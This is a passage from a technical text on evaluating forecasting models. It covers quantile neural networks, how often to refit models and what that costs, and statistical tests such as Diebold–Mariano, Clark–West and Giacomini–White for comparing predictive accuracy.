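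The models were neural networks that forecast seven quantiles of the outcome. The outcome should exceed the 95th percentile forecast, for example, only 5% of the time. The matching loss function is the pinball loss, which for quantile τ is τ times the absolute error if the outcome is above the forecast and 1 − τ times the absolute error if it is below. The networks had up to two hidden layers and a penalty on the squared weights. With no hidden layers, such a network is a penalised linear regression.

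The grid of settings had three depths, three widths, three activation functions (the curves that make a network nonlinear, though one here was a straight line), 40 penalties and eight loss functions. Chi and colleagues put the total at about 11,520 validation jobs. They multiplied by four activation functions, but their table lists three, which would give 8,640. Width and activation also make no difference when there is no hidden layer, so only 6,080 combinations are distinct. If each job covers all 239 monthly origins in the validation period, even these 6,080 combinations require about 1.45 million fits.

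They reduced the work with *warm starts*, beginning each month's fit from the previous month's weights. The first fit took 500 epochs, or passes through the training data, and each later one took 100. Over 239 forecast origins, that is 24,300 epochs instead of 119,500, or about 80% fewer.

To summarise so many settings, they measured each model's complexity by how much its fitted forecasts varied in the data up to January 1980, as a share of the variation with no penalty. At 0 the penalty is so strong that the forecast is a constant, and at 1 there is no penalty. The table below, calculated from their results, compares the loss in the test period with that of a constant forecast, the historical quantile. The penalised models use the complexity with the lowest loss in the validation period.

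| Quantile | Penalised network | Penalised linear model | Network, no penalty | Linear model, no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5th | −0.1% | −7.5% | +82.4% | +73.3% |
| 50th (median) | −4.7% | −7.0% | +50.3% | +13.2% |
| 90th | −25.1% | −21.5% | +6.3% | +7.2% |
| 95th | −17.4% | −28.2% | +29.9% | +28.3% |

Both kinds of model do worse than the constant forecast at all four quantiles without a penalty and better with one. When both are penalised, the hidden layers bring no consistent benefit, which supports Chi and colleagues' conclusion that shrinkage, the pull of a penalty towards zero, matters more than nonlinearity. The linear model's lead at three of the four quantiles may be due to chance, since the standard errors at the 95th percentile are about 8 percentage points for the network and 13 for the linear model.

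The best levels of complexity were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 in both periods, so settings chosen on the 1980s and 1990s still worked after 2000. This gives some support for tuning rarely, but the comparison used revised data and included no trees, which represent nonlinearity differently.

With frequent re-estimation, an extreme observation also affects the estimates immediately. After the start of the pandemic, the least-squares forecasts became erratic while the median forecasts stayed plausible. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the heavy weight that squared errors give to outliers.

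### Counting the fits

If the researcher tunes at every origin with K-fold, one type of model needs

P × H × S × K tuning fits + P × H final fits,

where P is the number of origins, H the number of horizons, S the number of settings and K the number of folds. H appears because a direct forecast needs a separate model for each horizon. With 360 monthly origins, 5 horizons, 20 settings and 5 folds, there are 180,000 tuning fits and 1,800 final fits. At two seconds per fit, the whole run takes 101 hours.

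If she re-tunes only every 24 origins (two years), as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues have done, she tunes 15 times, which takes 15 × 5 × 20 × 5 = 7,500 fits. She still refits the model at every origin, which adds 1,800 fits, so the total is 9,300 fits, or about five hours.

If she also replaces the five folds with a single validation period, the tuning fits drop to 1,500 and the total to 3,300. The final fits then make up more than half of the total, so further savings have to come mainly from making them faster or less frequent.

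### Faster fitting

Fits at different origins usually do not depend on each other, so the researcher can run them in parallel. With 16 processors, the 9,300 fits take about 20 minutes. Warm starts limit parallel running because each fit depends on the result of the one before it, but fits for different settings and horizons can still run at the same time.

Least squares hardly needs refitting at all, since its coefficients can be updated one observation at a time. Let b be the current coefficients and A the inverse of X′X, where X is the table of training predictors with a column of ones for the intercept. When a new training pair (x, y) is complete, with the same 1 included in x, the update is

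g = Ax / (1 + x′Ax)

b_new = b + g(y − x′b)

A_new = A − gx′A

The term y − x′b is the error that the old coefficients make on the new outcome, and g determines how far each coefficient moves. The update gives the same coefficients as a full refit. In the earlier example with eight observations, the first four pairs gave the line 0.4 + 1.2x, and the next pair was (1, 3). The old line forecasts 1.6, so the error is 1.4. Here g is (0.515, −0.121), which raises the intercept by 0.72 to 1.12 and lowers the slope by 0.17 to 1.03. The full refit gave the same line.

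At horizon h, the pair to add at origin t is (xₜ₋ₕ, yₜ). A similar formula removes the oldest row from a rolling window. The shortcut doesn't work when the researcher uses a new data vintage at each origin, because the old rows may change.

Linear models also have a shortcut for tuning. Leave-one-out cross-validation normally requires one fit per observation, but *lassopack* points out that a linear model needs only one fit in total. For ordinary least squares, dividing each residual by 1 − x′(X′X)⁻¹x, where x holds that row's predictors and X holds all the rows, gives the error the model would have made on that row if it had been left out.

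Standard trees have no such updating formula, because one new observation can change the first split. Suppose x has taken the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, with outcomes 0, 3, 3 and 5. The best first split separates x = 1 from the rest and leaves a total squared distance of 2.67. After the pair (5, 9) is added, that split leaves 24, while separating x = 5 from the rest leaves 12.75. The first split therefore moves, and everything below it changes. The researcher has to regrow the tree, or every tree in a forest. With boosting, she can keep the old trees and add new ones that fit the latest errors, but the old splits remain, so the result differs from a full refit.

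Warm starts, which begin each re-estimation from the previous estimates, help models that are fitted iteratively. A ridge regression has a single best set of coefficients, so the starting point affects only how long it takes to find them. But a neural network's final weights can depend on the starting point, so its forecast from one origin may depend on the earlier fits.

### Refitting less often

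When relationships are stable, using old coefficients raises forecast error only slightly. By the approximation used earlier, estimating k coefficients from n observations adds about kσ²/n to the expected squared error, or 0.0500σ² with 10 coefficients and 200 monthly observations. If the researcher refits once a year instead of every month, the coefficients are 5.5 months old on average, and the figure rises to 0.0514σ². A noticeably larger increase suggests that the relationship has changed or that the model's form was wrong.

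Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured the loss on two retail data sets. The M5 competition data has daily sales for 28,298 combinations of product and store at Walmart, and the VN1 competition data has weekly sales of 15,053 products by online sellers. The ten models were *global*, meaning that each learned from all the series at once. They were a linear regression, a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and five neural networks. The random forest and one of the neural networks ran only on the VN1 data because they were slow.

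Zanotti used an expanding window with fixed hyperparameters and scored a year of forecasts with horizons of up to 28 days or 13 weeks. The ten schedules ranged from refitting every week to fitting only once, at the start. The table gives results for some of the models. Zanotti put the series on one scale by dividing each RMSE by the training-data RMSE of a simple benchmark that repeats the value from a week earlier.

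| Data and model | Error: weekly / monthly / one fit | Seconds: weekly / monthly / one fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M5, linear regression | 0.760 / 0.759 / 0.759 | 11,372 / 3,275 / 964 |
| M5, XGBoost | 0.738 / 0.738 / 0.736 | 15,417 / 4,413 / 1,160 |
| M5, LightGBM | 0.754 / 0.754 / 0.754 | 44,428 / 13,245 / 4,256 |
| M5, simple neural network | 0.804 / 0.802 / 0.802 | 17,583 / 12,219 / 10,639 |
| VN1, linear regression | 7.564 / 7.444 / 7.560 | 236 / 66 / 17 |
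| VN1, random forest | 1.871 / 1.868 / 1.840 | 24,862 / 6,177 / 602 |
| VN1, XGBoost | 1.898 / 1.865 / 1.797 | 530 / 146 / 31 |
| VN1, simple neural network | 1.554 / 1.472 / 1.455 | 962 / 327 / 138 |

"Monthly" here means every 30 days for M5 and every four weeks for VN1. On the M5 data, refitting made almost no difference to these models. Less frequent refitting hurt quantile forecasts somewhat more, but their loss rose by no more than about 6% even with a single fit. Zanotti suggests that the models stayed accurate because demand patterns were stable.

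The VN1 results are weaker evidence. Many models did slightly better with fewer refits, but some were poor under every schedule, and a model that has learned little from its data can't lose much accuracy by going out of date. The linear regression's errors were more than seven times those of the benchmark used for scaling. Two of the neural networks both had an error of 1.960 under all ten schedules, which suggests that they were forecasting something close to a constant.

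Computing time closely follows the number of fits. On the M5 data, the difference in time between the weekly schedule (52 fits) and a single fit implies that each fit takes about 204 seconds for the linear regression and 136 for the simple neural network. But the network also takes about 10,500 seconds to produce the year's forecasts, compared with about 760 for the regression, so fitting it less often saves a much smaller share of its total time. On the VN1 data with weekly refits, the random forest took 105 times as long as the linear regression, while XGBoost took about twice as long.

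In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), Zanotti added 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition, covering finance, industry and other fields. The global models' errors again rose by less than 5%, even when the models were fitted only once. Two *local* methods, which fit a separate model to each series, got steadily less accurate as they were refitted less often. These were automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing, which forecasts from weighted averages that favour recent observations.

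The exponential smoothing result appears to conflict with earlier work by Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), which, according to Zanotti, found that updating exponential smoothing models less often did not harm their accuracy. That study compared several ways of updating the parameters, so the two studies may have updated different parts of the model between refits.

Neither result applies directly to a typical macroeconomic comparison, in which the researcher fits a random forest to one series with a few hundred rows. Such a forest is a local model, so it may not be as stable as forests trained on thousands of series.

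Averaging several models multiplies the computing time of every refit. In *The cost of ensembling* (2025), Zanotti found that averaging XGBoost and LightGBM on the M5 data took almost four times as long as using XGBoost alone and had a slightly higher error (0.741 compared with 0.739). On the VN1 data, the average of the two most accurate models had an error of 1.478, compared with 1.554 for the better of the two. But Zanotti picked these pairs by their accuracy over the same test year, so the VN1 gain may come partly from hindsight. The choice of models to average is a hyperparameter, and researchers should base it on forecasts whose outcomes were known at the forecast origin.

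### Old coefficients and new data

A researcher who refits a model once a year should still use the latest data for every forecast. Suppose she fits the autoregression ŷₜ₊₁ = 0.5 + 0.8yₜ in December, when y is 2, and y has risen to 4 by June. With the December coefficients and June's value, her forecast for July is 3.7. If she uses December's value instead, she has to apply the equation seven times, and her forecast is 2.4. That is a seven-month-ahead forecast, and scoring it as a one-month-ahead forecast would make the model look much worse than it is.

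Infrequent refitting can change the ranking of models even when they all have current inputs and the same refitting schedule. Suppose a researcher fits a forest to the level of inflation in January, when inflation has never been above 4%, and it climbs to 8% by June. The forest can't forecast more than 4% until the next refit, however high its inputs go. A regression on past inflation can follow the rise immediately. Monthly refits would at least have added the new highs to the forest's training data.

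Infrequent refitting also makes a rolling window slower to adapt, because the window drops its oldest observations only when the model is refitted. If a relationship breaks in February and the model is refitted every January, its forecasts for almost a year rely on a fit that includes no data from after the break. The researcher can check whether the timing of the refits affects the ranking by repeating the evaluation with the refits in a different month.

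The way errors are averaged can make frequent refits seem to help when they don't. In *Demand Forecasting for Platelet Usage*, Motamedi, Dawson and colleagues (2021) forecast daily platelet demand at four hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario. They refitted five models, including ARIMA, a lasso regression and a random forest, every 1, 7, 30 or 90 days. They concluded that all the models benefited from frequent refits, ARIMA most of all.

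However, they calculated a separate RMSE for each stretch between refits and then averaged the results. With daily refits, each stretch contains one forecast, so its RMSE is the absolute error. Errors of 2 and 6 then average 4, while the RMSE of both together is 4.47. Daily refitting would therefore get a lower average RMSE even if it left every forecast unchanged. Some of the reported RMSEs are also lower than the mean absolute error for the same model and schedule, which is impossible if both come from the same forecasts. To compare schedules fairly, researchers should pool the squared errors over the same dates before taking the square root.

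If she doesn't have the computing time to refit every model at every origin, she can refit them at a sample of perhaps 36 origins, including some from turbulent periods, and compare the errors with those from the sparse schedule at the same origins. If the gap in error between the regression and the forest changes noticeably, the sparse schedule is affecting the comparison.

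## Testing whether a difference in error is more than luck

Even when two models are equally good, one will have the lower RMSE in any particular sample. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives the example of two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from a survey and one from bond prices, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. The survey's lower error may only be luck. Economists usually judge such a gap with the Diebold–Mariano test, which Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995.

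### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test uses the *loss differential*, the difference between two models' losses on the same forecast:

dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ)

Here L is the loss function, and e₁ₜ and e₂ₜ are the two models' errors. With squared errors, the loss differential dₜ is positive whenever the second model's forecast was closer. If the models are equally accurate, the expected differential is zero. The researcher therefore divides the average differential, d̄, by its standard error and checks whether the result is too far from zero to be plausibly due to chance.

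Suppose a forecaster has 120 monthly forecasts from each model, and the differentials have a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.6. If the differentials are independent, the standard error is 0.6/√120, or 0.055, and the t-statistic is 1.46. Equally accurate models would produce a t-statistic at least this far from zero about 14% of the time, so the difference falls short of the usual 5% significance level, which requires a t-statistic of 1.96.

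Loss differentials are often autocorrelated, because a model that does well one month tends to do well the next. In that case 120 months contain less information than 120 independent draws. The test allows for this by using the long-run variance,

ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …),

where γ₀ is the variance of the differentials and γⱼ is the covariance between differentials j periods apart. The statistic is

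DM = d̄ / √(ω²/P).

If the correlation in the example is 0.3 between neighbouring months, 0.09 between months two apart, 0.027 between months three apart, and so on, ω² is 1.86 times the ordinary variance. The standard error rises to 0.075 and the t-statistic falls to 1.07.

She has to estimate the covariances from the same 120 numbers, and the t-statistic depends on how many she includes. With γ₁ alone, it is 1.15. The popular Newey–West estimator gives less weight to longer lags. With a single lag, it gives γ₁ half weight, and the t-statistic is 1.28. She can compute the t-statistic by regressing the differentials on a constant, using standard errors that allow for autocorrelation. Adding a recession indicator to the regression shows whether the gap in accuracy depends on the business cycle.

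The 95% confidence interval for the mean differential runs from −0.07 to 0.23, so the second model could be slightly worse than the first or a good deal better. A t-statistic of 1.07 therefore doesn't show that the models are equally accurate. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) reports that two sets of neural networks forecast the S&P 500 slightly less accurately than a no-change forecast over 966 trading days, with statistics of 1.35 and 1.15. It concludes that its test period was too short to detect any meaningful difference.

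### Long horizons and few forecasts

As noted earlier, even ideal forecasts have autocorrelated errors at long horizons, because the periods they cover overlap. Diebold and Mariano therefore recommended including the first h − 1 covariances. With few forecasts, the resulting test rejects too often. A correction from 1997, described by Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, multiplies the statistic by

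√([P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P] / P)

and compares it with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. For 120 one-month forecasts the factor is 0.996, which hardly matters. For 40 forecasts a year ahead it is 0.71. An apparently significant statistic of 2.5 then becomes 1.78, below the critical value of 2.02.

The test statistic uses the square root of the estimated variance, so no correction helps if that estimate is negative. This can happen because the covariances enter at full weight. For example, the differentials 1, −1, 1, −1 have a variance of 1 and a first covariance of −0.75, so with h = 2 the estimate is 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues with a horizon of six periods, the estimate was negative in about 20% of samples of 16 forecasts and more than 40% of samples of 8, but rarely in samples of 64. They cite four published studies that ran the test on fewer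 than 25 forecasts at horizons of six periods or more.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative estimate of the long-run variance as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test rejects equal accuracy. If 40% of estimates are negative, that rule alone produces a false rejection rate of 40%. Counting negative estimates as non-rejections avoids these false rejections but misses real differences. The method that did best in the simulations, by Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone, estimates the long-run variance from the strength of the m slowest cycles in the differentials. This estimate is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. It is imprecise because m is small, so the test uses a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With m = 4, the 5% critical value is 2.31.

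This version can also fail when autocorrelation is strong. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2021) simulated samples of 100 loss differentials, using random shocks with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives their results for m = 4 at the 5% level.

| Correlation of neighbouring differentials | Rejections, true mean 0 | Rejections, true mean 1 |
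| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.1% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.75 | 7.9% | 69.4% |
| 0.9 | 18.2% | 36.7% |
| 0.95 | 33.0% | 38.9% |

At a correlation of 0.95, the test rejects almost as often when the models are equally accurate as when they are not, so a rejection is little evidence that their accuracy differs. Simple benchmarks often cause such high correlation. If inflation stays above 2% for three years, a constant forecast of 2% is too low the whole time. Coroneo and Iacone used the test to compare that benchmark with an autoregression for euro-area inflation and found no significant difference, even at short horizons where the benchmark was less accurate.

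### Two meanings of equal accuracy

"Equally accurate" can refer to the models as they would forecast with unlimited data or to the forecasts a researcher can actually make. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, developed the theory for the former. His null hypothesis is

E[L(yₜ₊ₕ − ŷ₁(β₁\*)) − L(yₜ₊ₕ − ŷ₂(β₂\*))] = 0,

where β₁\* and β₂\* are the values that the estimated coefficients would settle on as the sample grew. Giacomini and White replace them with the estimates available at the forecast origin. Their hypothesis therefore counts estimation error as part of a method's performance.

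The two hypotheses can disagree even for very simple forecasts. Suppose a series is a constant mean plus independent noise with a variance of 1. One forecaster always predicts zero and another predicts the average of the last 25 observations. These are the expected squared errors:

| True mean | Forecast of zero | True mean, if known | Average of 25 observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
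| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

West's hypothesis compares the second and third columns and is true when the mean is 0. Giacomini and White's hypothesis compares the second and fourth and is true when the mean is 0.2. If the mean is 0.1, the model with a mean describes the series better, but someone with 25 observations should still forecast zero. Giacomini and White's hypothesis is therefore more relevant for ranking whole forecasting procedures.

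Giacomini and White also test whether anything known at the origin predicts which method will do better. The researcher multiplies each differential by variables such as the previous differential or a recession indicator, and tests whether the products average zero. If they don't, she can regress the differentials on those variables and use whichever method has the lower predicted loss. In a 2003 version of their paper, they applied the test to eight US series, using 146 predictors and three ways of condensing them. For the four price indexes, they could not distinguish any of the three from an autoregression. For the four measures of real activity, Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls coefficients toward values chosen in advance, generally did best.

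This stricter hypothesis is almost never exactly true. With squared errors, the expected differential at a given origin is

(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁) × (2E[y] − ŷ₁ − ŷ₂),

where E[y] is the expected outcome given what is known then. It is zero only if the forecasts are identical or the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (2020) derives this condition. The conditional test is therefore more useful for finding out when each method does better than for deciding whether they are equal.

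### Nested models

Two models are nested if the smaller one is the larger one with some coefficients set to zero. For example, an autoregression for inflation is nested in a regression that adds unemployment. If unemployment does not help predict inflation, its estimated coefficient converges to zero, and at that limit both models make the same forecast. The loss differential at the limiting coefficients is then zero in every period, so its variance is also zero. In a real sample, both the numerator and the denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic come only from estimation error, and their ratio does not follow a normal distribution.

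The larger model also starts at a disadvantage, because it has to estimate a coefficient that the smaller one correctly sets to zero. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, measure this disadvantage by writing the squared-error differential as

e₁² − e₂² = −2e₁(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂) − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²,

where model 1 is the smaller. If the extra predictors are useless, the smaller model's error is unrelated to the gap between the forecasts, and the first term averages roughly zero. The last term is negative whenever the forecasts differ, so the larger model tends to have the higher error. Clark and West add the squared gap back:

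fₜ₊ₕ = (yₜ₊ₕ − ŷ₁)² − [(yₜ₊ₕ − ŷ₂)² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²]

The researcher regresses f on a constant and rejects the smaller model if the t-statistic is above 1.282 for a 10% test or 1.645 for a 5% test. The test is one-sided because useful predictors can only make f positive on average. She needs standard errors that allow for autocorrelation if the horizon is longer than one period.

In 48 sets of one-step simulations with useless extra predictors, the adjusted test at a nominal 10% level typically rejected about 8% of the time. The unadjusted test typically rejected less than 1% of the time, so it would also miss many predictors that do help. The adjusted statistic isn't exactly normal, so Clark and West rely on Clark and McCracken's tables of its distribution for one-step forecasts from large samples. For all 400 tabulated combinations under an expanding window, the normal critical value of 1.282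 gives a false rejection rate between 5% and 10%.

The Clark–West test can favour a model with a higher RMSE. Suppose the smaller model's mean squared error is 4.00, the larger model's is 4.05, and the average squared difference between their forecasts is 0.15. The adjusted difference is 4.00 − (4.05 − 0.15) = 0.10, in favour of the larger model. If this is significant, the extra predictors contain useful information, but the researcher would still have made better forecasts without them. The test addresses West's hypothesis, so citing it as evidence that one method "forecasts better" misdescribes the result.

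A random forest's forecasts can be far from the benchmark's, which makes the adjustment large. The formula simplifies to f = 2e₁(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁), which is positive on average if the benchmark tends to be too low when the forest's forecast is higher. A significant result would therefore suggest that mixing some of the forest's forecast into the benchmark's would reduce the error, but it would not show which of them is more accurate alone. The Clark–McCracken tables behind the critical values are also for regressions fitted by least squares.

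### A forest and a regression on an expanding window

No standard theory covers this comparison. West's approach relies on how a small error in the coefficients changes the expected loss. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise squared error, where the slope of the loss is zero, so small errors in them barely change the expected loss. For non-nested regressions scored on squared error, estimation error can therefore be ignored in large samples, and the ordinary Diebold–Mariano standard error is correct. If the same regressions are scored on absolute error, the slope generally isn't zero and the standard error may need an extra term.

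The argument requires forecasts that change smoothly with a fixed number of coefficients. Formally, West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, require the forecast errors to be twice continuously differentiable in those coefficients. A tree's forecast jumps when a split moves past the latest value of a predictor, and a forest has no fixed list of coefficients.

Giacomini and White allow any estimation method, including non-parametric ones such as forests, but they require the estimation window to have a maximum length. This keeps estimation error from vanishing as the number of forecasts grows. They say that this requirement rules out an expanding window, so their theory covers a forest estimated on a rolling window but not on an expanding one.

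Escanciano and Parra (2024), in *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, extend West's approach to some machine-learning methods. They show that the usual test is valid if the slope is zero and the estimates improve quickly enough with more data. The speed matters because the statistic multiplies the average loss by √P. Estimating a regression adds roughly kσ²/R to the expected loss, as before, and √P times this shrinks as P and R grow together. For the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, the added loss may shrink only in proportion to √(log p / R), where p is the number of predictors. If P equals R, multiplying by √P leaves √(log p), which doesn't shrink. The lasso improves faster if only a few predictors matter. Escanciano and Parra recommend keeping P well below R, but their proofs are for the fixed scheme.

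*Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts* (Quaini, 2026) covers models refitted at every date on overlapping windows. When a researcher trains a model on one loss and scores it on another, its method subtracts a term that cancels the main effect of estimation error. In simulations with lasso and neural-network forecasts, this greatly reduced false rejections. The worked cases don't include forests. Even when the losses match, the usual test fails if the two models' forecasts converge to the same limit. This could happen with a forest and a regression if none of the predictors help, since both could then end up forecasting the historical mean.

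In practice, researchers who compare the two on an expanding window run the Diebold–Mariano test and treat the loss differential as roughly stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocovariances stay the same over time. This can't be exactly true, because both models improve as the window grows. What matters for the test is how much the gap between the models changes. The kσ²/R approximation gives the regression's part of that change, but the forest's part has no simple formula. Diebold argues that such drift "may be small" and that shocks common to both models often cancel out of the differential. He also recommends checking, by plotting the differentials, examining their autocorrelations and testing for trends and breaks. (He objects more broadly to comparing models in this way at all, because it wastes data.)

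Repeating the comparison with a rolling window is a useful check, since Giacomini and White's theory then applies. If the forest is significantly better with both windows, the approximation probably isn't responsible for the result. She should also refit the forest with several random seeds. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (2026) used ten seeds to forecast interest rates over 115 months. For maturities of four years or more, the forest significantly beat a no-change forecast with every seed. For maturities of a year or less, it did slightly better with some seeds and slightly worse with others, so a single seed could have given either result.

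### When the test diverges

Stationary differentials do not guarantee a valid test. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample to claims by Diebold and by Giacomini and White that the statistic is approximately normal. The forecasts in the table of expected errors above can illustrate the problem. The true mean is 0.2, and one forecast is always zero. The other is an average of 25 observations, but under the fixed scheme, so the researcher calculates it once and never updates it.

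Before she sees the data, the two forecasts have the same expected squared error, so Giacomini and White's hypothesis is true. But once she has calculated the average, its error is fixed. An average of 0.25 is only 0.05 from the true mean, so it has a lower expected squared error than the forecast of zero in every later period, while an average of −0.1 has a higher one. With more forecasts, the test becomes more likely to detect a difference that came from one draw of 25 observations. The differentials are stationary, but they all contain the same estimation error, so the covariance between them doesn't fade as they get further apart.

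McCracken's (2019) working paper, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence*, reports the underlying simulations, which measured how often a 5% test rejects in this example.

| Number of forecasts | 25 | 75 | 125 | 175 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed scheme | 15% | 24% | 33% | 39% | 70% |
| Rolling window of 25 | 7% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 3% |

A rolling window avoids the divergence because it eventually replaces all 25 observations. However, consecutive windows overlap, so even one-step differentials can be correlated for up to 24 periods. At a twelve-period horizon, the rolling version rejected 20% of the time with 25 forecasts and 7% with 1,000.

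These simulations don't cover expanding windows, which should be somewhere in between. The estimates at two distant origins still share all the early observations, but their errors shrink as the window grows. The hypothesis is also a problem, because in the example the estimated mean is less accurate than a forecast of zero with fewer than 25 observations and more accurate with more than 25, so the two methods can be equally accurate at only one origin. With an expanding window, it makes more sense to test whether the differentials average zero over the P origins evaluated. McCracken mentions a 2015 test of this hypothesis by Clark and McCracken, designed for nested models.

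### Comparing many models

Testing each of 20 models against a benchmark at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false rejection, if none is better than the benchmark and the tests are independent. Suppose the best of the 20 has a t-statistic of 2.1, which by itself has a one-sided p-value of 1.8%. But the best of 20 independent models that are no better than the benchmark would reach 2.1 about 30% of the time.

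Forecasts of the same series are rarely independent, so the true figure depends on how closely the models' errors move together. Halbert White's *reality check*, published in 2000, estimates it by resampling. The null hypothesis is that no model beats the benchmark. The researcher

1. calculates each model's average loss differential against the benchmark and records the largest;
2. draws blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement, until she has P dates, and uses the same dates for every model so that their correlations survive;
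3. subtracts each model's original average from its new one, which removes any real advantage, and records the largest result;
4. repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and calculates how often the resampled maximum exceeds the original one.

That share is the p-value. The procedure resamples stored losses, so it doesn't require refitting any forests. Its main weakness is that adding very poor, erratic models can make a good one harder to detect. A later version by Peter Hansen reduces this problem by dividing each average by its standard error and giving less weight to models that are clearly worse than the benchmark.

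*Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets* (Hubrich and West, 2008) compares a benchmark with a small number of regressions that all nest it. It applies the Clark–West adjustment to each regression and tests the largest t-statistic. This method also avoids refitting the models.

If there is no natural benchmark, researchers often use the *model confidence set*, by Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason. The procedure starts with every model and tests whether all are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the researcher removes the worst model and tests the rest again, until the test no longer rejects. At the 90% level, the models that remain should include the best one in at least 90% of samples. If the regression, the forest and the historical mean all remain, the researcher can't tell from her data which of them is the most accurate.

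Each of these methods corrects only for the models she includes. If she tried 30 versions of a forest and entered only the best one, the p-value is too low. It is also too low if she tried several dates for the first forecast and reported only the most favourable.

### Accuracy that shifts over time

A model that is more accurate than its rival for ten years and then less accurate for ten may have an average differential close to zero. Clark and McCracken's rolling-window interest rate forecasts, described earlier, went from slightly worse than the expanding-window forecasts to much better.

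The simplest way to see such changes is to plot the running total of the loss differentials. The total rises when the second model has the smaller loss and falls when it has the larger one. In the earlier example with eight observations, subtracting the tree's squared errors from the linear model's gives running totals of 0.96, 1.58, 2.70 and −7.84. The tree is more accurate in the first three periods, but its error in the fourth more than cancels that gain. A steady slope suggests a lasting advantage, while a flat plot with one abrupt change suggests that the ranking depends on a single episode.

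Almost any such plot will have stretches that look like a change in performance. The *fluctuation test*, by Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi (2010), checks whether they are more than chance. The researcher chooses a window of m forecasts, moves it along the P differentials and calculates at each position

Fₜ = (sum of the m differentials) / (ω√m),

where ω comes from the full set of forecasts. The null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate at every date. She rejects it if F goes beyond the critical value anywhere. Because she is looking at the most extreme of many windows, the critical value is higher than 1.96. For a two-sided 5% test it is about 2.8 if the window covers half the forecasts and 3.0 if it covers 30%.

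Suppose the differentials average 0.4 in the first 60 months and −0.4 in the next 60, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around each average. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is zero. The standard deviation over all 120 months is 0.72, because it includes the shift, so F for the first 60 months is 0.4/(0.72/√60), or 4.3. However, the shift makes the differentials look autocorrelated. If she includes four lags with Newey–West weights, ω rises and F falls to about 2.9, which is only just significant. A briefer or smaller reversal could easily go undetected. She should also choose the window length before looking at the results.

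### Choosing a model by significance

Many researchers keep the benchmark unless a rival is significantly better, which is sensible for claiming a discovery but can be a poor way to choose a forecast. Suppose a forest's true advantage over a regression is one standard error of the average differential. A researcher who chooses the model with the lower error will pick the forest 84% of the time, while one who requires significance in a one-sided 5% test will pick it only 26% of the time. If the forest is instead worse by the same amount, the first researcher will wrongly pick it 16% of the time and the second only 0.4%. If both cases are equally likely, the first will choose correctly 84% of the time and the second 63%.

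Costantini and Kunst (2018) used simulated series to examine whether adding a significance test to a forecasting contest makes the chosen forecasts more accurate. They point out that adding a test tends to favour the simpler model. They compared several tests, including two versions of Diebold–Mariano and the Giacomini–White test, with choosing a model by AIC. In an earlier version of the study, from 2011, adding a test did not improve accuracy for many of the linear and nonlinear processes they simulated.

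The result depends on what the researcher believes beforehand. If most of the complicated models she tries are worse than the benchmark, requiring a significant difference before switching protects her from many bad choices. This requirement also makes sense if switching is expensive, for example because the forest needs data she would have to buy every month.

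## The cost in observations and the case for using the full sample

A recursive evaluation divides a fixed sample of T observations into R observations for the first fit and P for scoring forecasts. For one-step forecasts, T = R + P, so each observation added to the first fit leaves one fewer forecast to score. If R is small, the early forecasts come from badly estimated models, and their errors count in the final score. If P is small, the average loss is too noisy to show which model is better.

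### How many forecasts a comparison needs

The number of forecasts needed depends on how closely the two models' errors move together. Suppose both sets of errors are normal with a variance of 1. A squared normal error has a variance of 2, and if the errors have a correlation of r, their squares have a correlation of r². The loss differential then has a variance of

2 + 2 − 2 × 2r² = 4(1 − r²).

Two reasonable models of the same series tend to miss in the same direction because neither can foresee the shocks to that series. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.95, the difference in their squared errors has a variance of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.62, with mean squared error scaled to 1. If one model's mean squared error is 5% lower (about 2.5% lower in RMSE), the expected t-statistic from P forecasts is 0.05√P/0.62. It reaches 1.96 at about 600 forecasts, or 50 years of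 monthly data. Even then, the researcher has only a 50% chance of a significant result, since the actual t-statistic is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. An 80% chance requires an expected t-statistic of 2.80, which takes about 1,220 forecasts.

The table gives the number of forecasts needed for an 80% chance in other cases.

| Correlation of the errors | 5% gap in mean squared error | 10% gap | 20% gap |
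| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 4,520 | 1,130 | 280 |
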